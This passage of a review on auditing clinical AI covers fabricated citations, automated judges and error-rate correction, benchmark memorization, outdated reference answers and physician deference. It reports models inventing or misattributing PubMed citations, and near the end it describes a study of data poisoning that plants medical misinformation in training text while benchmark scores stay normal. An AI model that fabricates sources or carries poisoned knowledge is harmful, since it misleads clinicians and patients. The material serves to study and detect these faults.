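A citation with a real PubMed number may still point to an unrelated paper, or to a relevant one that doesn't support the claim. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to cite papers by PubMed number. Of the 577 numbers it gave, 34 (5.9%) did not exist, 455 (78.9%) belonged to unrelated papers, and 88 (15.3%) belonged to relevant ones. Checking only whether the numbers existed would have passed 94% of them. PubMed holds tens of millions of records with mostly consecutive numbers, so a made-up number usually belongs to some paper.

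A reviewer therefore has to compare the title and authors as well, then find the passage that supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a way to speed this up by having the model supply an exact quotation with each claim. Ordinary code checks that the quotation appears in the source, and an automated judge decides whether it fully supports the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 24.9% overall, largely because it failed to copy quotations exactly. Claude Opus 5 copied them exactly but left out context that its claims needed.

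*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the decision. A real mouse study can support a claim about mice but still be a poor reason to treat a patient. Reviewers need to read the source with some suspicion, because physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) who thought a citation supported an answer tended to accept the answer even when it was wrong.

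A model can also avoid fabricated references by citing vaguely. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested models on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but 34 named a guideline without enough detail to find the passage, and reviewers could fully verify only three. Reviewers verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. The two reviewers initially agreed on 80.9% of the citations they both classified (kappa 0.70), then settled the rest by searching PubMed and three other sources in a fixed order.

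Invented references have also reached the published papers that grounded systems search. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) describe their team's audit of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers, published from January 2023 to February 2026, in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*. Their software compared each reference's title with the PubMed record for the reference's number. A language model then removed mismatches caused only by formatting differences. The software counted a remaining reference as fabricated if it could not find the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

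The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked 500 of the software's results and upheld 91% of its fabrication verdicts. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. The software skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number, so it would have missed any invented reference that lacked one. Practical Neurology notes that the audit also couldn't determine the cause, which might be a language model, deliberate misconduct or a company that sells fake papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with a second study, which estimated about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That study covered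 more fields and used a different method, so the two counts can't be compared directly.

Citation-checking software can itself produce most of the apparent fabrications it reports. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a result from its own earlier version, which reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no real work. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces and stray text had damaged many of the identifiers. When İlter read the references from the survey papers' source files, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated.

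Those 13 were hard to find. Nine combined parts of real publications with invented authors or altered titles. Two of the nine had the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm them. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. İlter found the others by reading the entries, with help from an AI assistant.

In the orthodontic audit, 78 answers counted as hallucinations under the broader definition only because the software could not complete a lookup. A citation checker therefore needs a third result for failed lookups, besides "found" and "not found".

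### How auditors test an automated judge

Hospitals produce far more text than reviewers can read, so many audits rely on an automated judge. To test the judge, people grade some of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The auditor then calculates the share of wrong answers the judge catches and the share of correct answers it wrongly flags.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of whether a cited observation supported a medical claim. Two physicians graded 300 claims and agreed with the judge on 91.3% of them. The kappa was 0.82, close to the 0.87 between the two physicians.

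Physicians and the automated judge, GPT-5.5, disagreed mostly about small inferences. For example, one source advised against a drug if a patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose change. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter judgment is reasonable, since a drug that doctors avoid below 30 may also need a lower dose somewhat above 30. Auditors have to decide in advance whether such inferences count as supported.

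CGBENCH's judge, which compared models' explanations with the experts', was much weaker. Queen and colleagues asked it about each pair of explanations 20 times, varied the order of the two, and took the majority verdict. They tried three prompts and compared the results with a manual review of 40 outputs. The best prompt had an F1 of 0.744, and one that also included the full paper scored 0.723.

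Despite an F1 of 0.744, the judge was seriously biased toward accepting explanations. It recognized every matching pair but only 45% of the pairs that did not match, so it accepted more than half of the bad explanations. Asking it 20 times could not correct this, because the errors were consistent.

### Correcting the error rate that a judge reports

Even a fairly good judge can badly overstate the error rate if most answers are sound. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the judge catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the result would be:

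| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The judge reports an error rate of 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate, and 95 of its 135 flags are false alarms. The reported rate consists of the false flags plus the real errors it caught:

Reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

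Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here, that is (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.035 ÷ 0.70 = 0.05, or 5%.

The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If the judge's real false-flag rate were 8% instead of 10%, the same 13.5% flag rate would mean a true error rate of 7.6%. If it were 12%, the true error rate would be 2.2%. People would have to grade roughly 860 sound answers to estimate the false-flag rate to within two percentage points.

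In CGBENCH, the judge marked 51.4% of GPT-4o's explanations as not matching the experts' when the prompt contained no examples. If it caught 45% of mismatches, as it did in the manual review, and raised no false flags, the true mismatch rate would be 0.514 ÷ 0.45, or 114%. That is impossible, so the judge must have caught a larger share here. The published scores imply that the review included only about 20 mismatched pairs, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Even at 66%, about 78% of GPT-4o's explanations would be mismatches. The judge's figure is therefore probably much too low, but the review was too small to show by how much.

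A judge's two rates can also change from one model to another, for example if one writes longer answers, so an auditor who compares models should have people grade a sample of each model's answers. The correction fixes only the total and doesn't identify which answers are wrong. To find those, reviewers have to read the flagged answers and a random sample of the passed ones. In the worked example, about one passed answer in 87 is wrong, so a reviewer who read 100 passed answers would find about one error that the judge missed.

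### Repeated runs and fixed calculations

Some answers need no judge because ordinary software can calculate the correct result. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested models on a task of this kind, selecting genes from a differential expression table, which lists how strongly each gene's activity differs between two groups of samples. A standard program, DESeq2, had already calculated the statistics, so the models only had to apply a stated rule, such as a false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives) of at most 5%.

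In March 2026, Riasat reported results for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 from ten runs of each task. The table shows the overlap between two gene lists, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the correct list, rate of 5% or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With the correct list, rate of 5% to 10% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
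| With the correct top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Between repeated runs of the top-20 task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between two wordings of a top-20 task | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

On the top-20 task, each of the three models repeated its own list every time, but only Gemini's was right. GPT-5.2's overlap of 0.14 means that it chose about five of the 20 correct genes, and it chose the same wrong ones in all ten runs. An auditor who checked only consistency would have rated the three models equally reliable.

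Rewording the prompt exposed a weakness that repeating it did not. Gemini's lists for the two wordings shared only about three of 20 genes. The prompts were partly responsible, because one emphasized statistical significance and the other emphasized the size of the difference, which can justify different rankings. Claude got a perfect score for consistency between wordings, but its answers agreed with the correct list in none of the tasks.

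In a separate ranking task, Claude also returned 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table. The model may have failed a simple filter so completely because it never received the table in a readable form. An auditor should rule this out before attributing the errors to the model's reasoning. The study used only one dataset, so it doesn't show how often models fail like this.

Software can catch these errors by running the same filter on the table and comparing the lists. A search of the gene column would expose every invented identifier. The same approach works for other tasks with a fixed rule, such as adding up ACMG/AMP points, matching a DNA change to its protein position or checking whether a blood test falls within a trial's 14-day window. For these tasks, a laboratory can use software to produce the answer and the language model only to explain it.

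## What can a model that passes an audit still get wrong?

A model can pass an audit and still misclassify a variant that is new to it, misread a patient's own description of their symptoms, or make a serious error once in a few hundred reports. An audit result holds for the questions asked, the reference answers used for grading, and the model version tested. But clinics rely on that result for new patients, often with a newer version.

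### Questions the model has seen before

ClinVar and the best-known medical exam questions are public, so they may be part of a model's training text. If a model has memorized a variant's classification, it scores as well on that variant as a model that classified it from the evidence. But memorization doesn't help the model classify a new variant found by a laboratory.

To show what memorized answers look like, Wu and colleagues built two systems that exploited their own benchmark of treatment plans. They had released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. For one system, they pasted the released cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the other, they further trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on the released material. Both systems were almost perfect on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. An auditor who used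 only the released cases could have recommended a weak model for treatment advice.

In ordinary models the effect seems to be smaller. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models only the answer choices from 2,576 exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8%, either from memory or by working backward from distinctive choices. When given the full questions, the models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on those they could reconstruct, perhaps partly because these were easier. But the largest group by far, 56% to 71% of all questions, were ones a model answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Memory may therefore add a few points to an exam score without explaining most of it.

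A more direct check is to test the model only on material published after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cutoff than on the full set, though the largest drop was only 3.99%. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. Later cases can be harder or depend on new guidelines, so leaked answers may not explain the whole drop.

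Other comparisons show no sign of a leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored at least 96.5% on the text questions of all 24 exams in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models did slightly worse on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones.

There is only weak evidence that models interpret variants less accurately when the expert entries postdate their training. Queen and colleagues compared ClinGen entries from before and after November 2024, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. GPT-4o's precision on the full evidence code fell from 0.393 to 0.267, and o4-mini's fell from 0.431 to 0.280. Judging by the margins of error, the later group had only about 15 cases, so the drops could easily be due to chance. o4-mini also found a larger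 share of the experts' codes in the later group than in the earlier one.

Another hint that GPT-4o relied on memory comes from a test that replaced papers with catalog numbers. The model could still tell pathogenic from benign evidence when it had the right paper's number, but its precision nearly halved, to 0.462, when the number was random. It apparently linked the real numbers to something it had learned, although an irrelevant number may also have confused it.

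An auditor who tests a model only on entries newer than its training data has to check when the information first became public. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark based on new biomedical papers, dates each paper by its earliest appearance, which ruled out 95 candidates with older preprints. A variant that enters ClinVar this month may also have appeared in a paper years ago. Ye and colleagues removed variants that had any earlier ClinVar entry and excluded the whole OTOF gene from their protein model's training. Their test date of January 2024 would be much too early for a current chat model, since *BioStudyBench* lists training cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, because it still uses that knowledge.

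A model with web access can also look up the reference answer during the test. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, checked for this in the logs of every run on their 223 recent genomics cases and found no instance of it. Another remedy is to replace the questions regularly. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a medical benchmark that researchers can regenerate for this purpose.

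### Taking away the right option

An auditor can also change the options in a familiar question to test whether a model relies on recognizing the answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should pick the new option because the diagnosis was no longer listed, but one that had only learned to recognize the familiar option would probably pick one of the three wrong ones.

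All six models, from 2024 and early 2025, did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three lost 26 to 37 points, but the paper's text and table disagree about which model had which drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the only two trained to reason before answering.

These drops don't prove that the models memorized the questions. Exam writers seldom make "none of the other answers" correct, so a model may have learned to avoid that option. The test is also small, so DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be from about 3 to 19 points.

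Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed the answer choices altogether. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points). Part of the loss comes from the questions, because a "which of the following" question can have several reasonable answers without its choices, and the automated judge accepted only answers that matched the key. But patients' cases don't come with four answer choices, so a clinic that plans to ask a model open questions should use open questions in its audit.

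### What the test set contains

A model can score well because of the mix of cases it is tested on. For example, pathogenic variants are much more common in some genomic contexts than in others, so a model can score well partly by recognizing the context. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) reports this problem in large AI models trained on genomic data. These models score DNA changes directly and are not chat models such as GPT-5.

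Suppose a test contains 2,000 variants, and a model gives every variant in the same region the same score:

| Region | Pathogenic variants | Benign variants | Model's score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for protein | 500 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Does not code for protein | 10 | 990 | 0.1 |

The model does not distinguish pathogenic variants from benign ones within either region, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Its AUROC over both regions together is 0.82, because nearly all the pathogenic variants are in the coding region and most of the benign ones are not. The model would not help a laboratory choose between two coding variants. The remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each region and type of variant. Genes may need separate calculations too, since *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) reports that the performance of prediction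 programs varies from gene to gene.

A chat model that leans toward "pathogenic" will likewise look accurate on a test where most of the reference answers are "pathogenic". Some tests also leave out the hardest cases. *AnnotateMissense* (2026), which compares a prediction program with newer ClinVar entries, excludes variants whose class is uncertain or in conflict. Such a test can't show whether a system would call uncertain variants pathogenic, as AIVA did for about one in six.

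An audit of clinical cases may cover only the easiest stage. Technology Networks describes a study in which 21 models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did poorly at the earlier step of listing the diagnoses to investigate.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports more favorable results from a test of ten models on hospital cases. Scores for diagnosis and reasoning were closely linked and differed by less than three points in all 3,033 results. The paper's conclusion that this rules out superficial pattern matching is too strong, because a model that merely recognized a disease could still write a good justification for it. Auditors can test how a model reaches a diagnosis by releasing the case information step by step, as in Microsoft's simulated cases.

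### Reference answers that change

A reference answer that is sound on the day of the audit can be out of date a year later. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of hereditary cancer tests in which 7.7% of distinct uncertain variants later changed class. Because many patients share the same variants, the changes affected 24.9% of all uncertain results reported. If an audit included 200 uncertain variants and 7.7% of them changed, about 15 of its reference answers would be obsolete. Scoring against those answers would penalize a model that gave the newer class and reward one that had memorized the old class.

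Affected patients may not hear of the change. In a survey cited by Ravi and colleagues, 40% of cancer genetic counselors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often recontacted patients. A patient may therefore give a model an old report that was correct when the laboratory wrote it.

Some mistakes in the reference answers mainly affect particular groups. Ravi and colleagues note that misclassification and reclassification disproportionately affect ancestry groups with little reference data. One reason is that laboratories treat rarity as evidence of harm, under a criterion called PM2. If 2% of people in a group carry a variant but databases include hardly anyone from that group, the variant will look extremely rare, and the laboratory may apply PM2 and lean toward "pathogenic".

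If an audit's answer key contains a laboratory's mistake, a model that repeats the mistake passes. A patient whose harmless variant is labeled pathogenic may then undergo needless surveillance. Breaking down the model's accuracy by ancestry won't reveal the mistake, because accuracy is measured against the same key. Someone has to recheck a sample of the key's variants against newer population data.

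Reference answers can also depend on the tools under test. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of the gene ACVRL1, points out that ClinVar classifications can draw on the prediction program REVEL. If a model also uses REVEL, testing it against ClinVar partly compares REVEL with itself. The study repeated its tests on 117 variants with better evidence and got similar results, but only nine of these variants were benign, too few to establish whether this overlap had affected the original results. *AnnotateMissense* describes its results as agreement with ClinVar, not as independent clinical validation.

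An auditor can record which ClinVar release supplied the answers, keep the model's output, and regrade it against later releases. When qualified laboratories disagree about a variant, as they did in the pilot of the new ACMG/AMP standard, the auditor can report the model's agreement with each class instead of declaring one correct.

### Errors too rare for the sample

If a model makes no serious error in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%. With a true rate p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

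p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in a 300-case audit, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is still about 1%, or 500 errors in a laboratory that writes 50,000 reports. To rule out more than 50 errors with the same confidence, an auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an error. If the auditor finds one error in 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The same problem arises when a system searches for something rare. Ravi and colleagues' software looks through online health forums for people whose genetic results may be out of date. They calculate that 1,000 random posts would contain about three relevant ones. Even if the software found all three, its true detection rate could be as low as 29%.

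*AusClinBench* accounts for this uncertainty by judging the leading model on its confidence interval, not on its score alone. With 142 questions, a model's whole 95% confidence interval lies above 95% only if it makes at most two errors. However, the benchmark's developers raised the pass mark to 95% after they knew some of the results. A clinic should set its own pass mark before it sees any results.

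An auditor can find rare errors faster by oversampling the cases where an error would do the most harm, such as variants that would lead to surgery. The error rate in that sample does not estimate the rate in routine work, so the audit also needs a random sample.

A model may also answer correctly once and fail the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each task six times per model and calculated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 right if given each variant in a family four times.

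| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models passed an average of 96.9% of tasks on a single try and 85.8% on all 16 tries. If failures had been independent across tries, the second figure would have been about 60%. It is higher because failures cluster on particular tasks. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every try, and the rest came from tasks it sometimes passed, which an audit with only one try per task could have recorded as passes.

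When one of the top 12 models failed any variant in a family, it usually failed only one of the four. An audit with a single version of each question would often have missed the failure. For a clinical audit, this means asking about the same patient in several wordings and repeating each wording several times.

The exact figures don't apply to clinical work. None of the task categories is medical, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one model had failed.

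### When patients and doctors use the model

Audits usually present cases in tidy medical language, which patients don't use. *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*, published in 2024 by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, describes a test of ten models on questions about 63 genetic conditions. Accuracy on textbook-style questions ranged from 21% to 90%, with GPT-4 the best. When patients described their own conditions, the best model was right 21% of the time and the worst 1%.

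Many of these patients had extremely rare diseases, which explains part of the drop. But the models did better when the researchers wrote standard questions about the same diseases, so the patients' wording also mattered. All ten models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Auditors can still use the method of testing the same conditions in patients' own words and in standard language.

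Lay users also decide what to tell a model and what to do with its answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical situations. The three models tested identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone. People using those models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources. An audit of the models alone would have missed nearly all of this failure.

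Even a correct answer may be unfit to give to a patient. Ravi and colleagues' software drafted messages to forum users whose variants seemed to have been reclassified, but did not send them. A clinician judged 27 of 30 drafts factually sound but only 15 fit to send.

Doctors don't necessarily benefit from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone was 90% accurate, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025).

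Wrong advice from a model can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, even though all the physicians had taken a course on using AI.

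In a randomized genomics study, Zheng and colleagues had 45 professionals interpret cases without AI, with the general chatbot DeepSeek, and with ClinGeX, their own system of specialized genomics tools. The table shows how often the final answer agreed with an expert panel's.

| Task | No AI | DeepSeek | ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the variant criteria | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Interpreting rare-disease cases | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
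| Cancer treatment decisions | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

Each percentage comes from 45 answers, so the first row compares ten right answers without AI to seven with DeepSeek. That difference could be due to chance, but the evidence codes suggest a real effect. ClinGeX reduced the rate of unsupported codes by 10.4 percentage points compared with no AI and by 15.3 points compared with DeepSeek, so the rate was about five points higher with DeepSeek than without AI. This would be expected if DeepSeek users accepted advice from a model that, like GPT-4o in CGBENCH, too readily judges criteria to be met.

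An audit can measure deference to the model only if it includes the people who will use it. The auditor can insert known errors into some of the advice and count how many the doctors catch. If the doctors record their own judgment first, the auditor can also see whether the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one.

### Updated models and poisoned training data

A provider can replace the model a clinic uses without the clinic changing anything. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash during Kelly and colleagues' work and sent its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact model identifier, settings and time of every request because, they note, providers update hosted models without notice.

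A model's settings can matter as much as its version. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the amount of reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for answering correctly in all 16 attempts fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. A hospital that lowered this setting to save money would get much less consistent answers from the same model.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, argues that changing the model creates a new test, which has to be measured again. A clinic can apply this by keeping a private set of questions and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt, settings or database changes. It should compare the old and new answers one by one, because both versions might score 97% on 300 questions but make their nine errors on different questions. Staff who have learned to watch for the old errors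 will then miss the new ones.

A model can also have a hidden fault from the start. Data poisoning, which Artsi and colleagues list among the technical risks of clinical use, means planting false statements in the text a model learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by replacing as little as 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The models produced more harmful medical statements but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

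Benchmarks can miss poisoning because they include only a few questions on each of many topics, while an attacker needs to corrupt only one topic. Adding more exam questions is an inefficient way to fix this. A clinic is more likely to detect poisoning if it checks the model's open-ended answers against a trusted source, focusing on the drugs, genes and diseases it uses the model for.

### Audits that exaggerate the risk

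An audit can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the auditor selects prompts because models fail on them, the failure rate describes those prompts, not ordinary use. In the orthodontic audit, for example, nearly all the serious errors came from questions about inventions. A test that requires a single-letter answer and doesn't allow follow-up questions can also count an error where the model would have asked for the missing detail in a real conversation.

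Results from old models also overstate the risk. On MedQA, Llama 2 70B scored 62.5% in 2023. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 91.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, which is about an eighth the size and which a hospital could run on its own computers. Someone who judged small models by the older result would expect more than four times as many errors as Qwen made.

Even an accurate error rate is hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people working alone got 90.8% of the original tasks right, fewer than the best models did on a single try, although nobody tested whether people were consistent over 16 tries. In Zheng and colleagues' study, unaided professionals agreed with the expert panel less than a third of the time. A system that agreed with the panel on half of those cases would look unreliable without that comparison, but it would do better than the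 people it was meant to help.

A model should be compared with what people would otherwise use. In the NHGRI study, the models' accuracy fell when the researchers replaced medical terms with everyday words, but seven of the ten still did better than a Google search. For a patient with no access to a geneticist, that search may be the realistic alternative. Similarly, a hospital that finds serious errors in 4% of a model's reports can't tell whether to stop using the model until someone has graded the staff's reports the same way.
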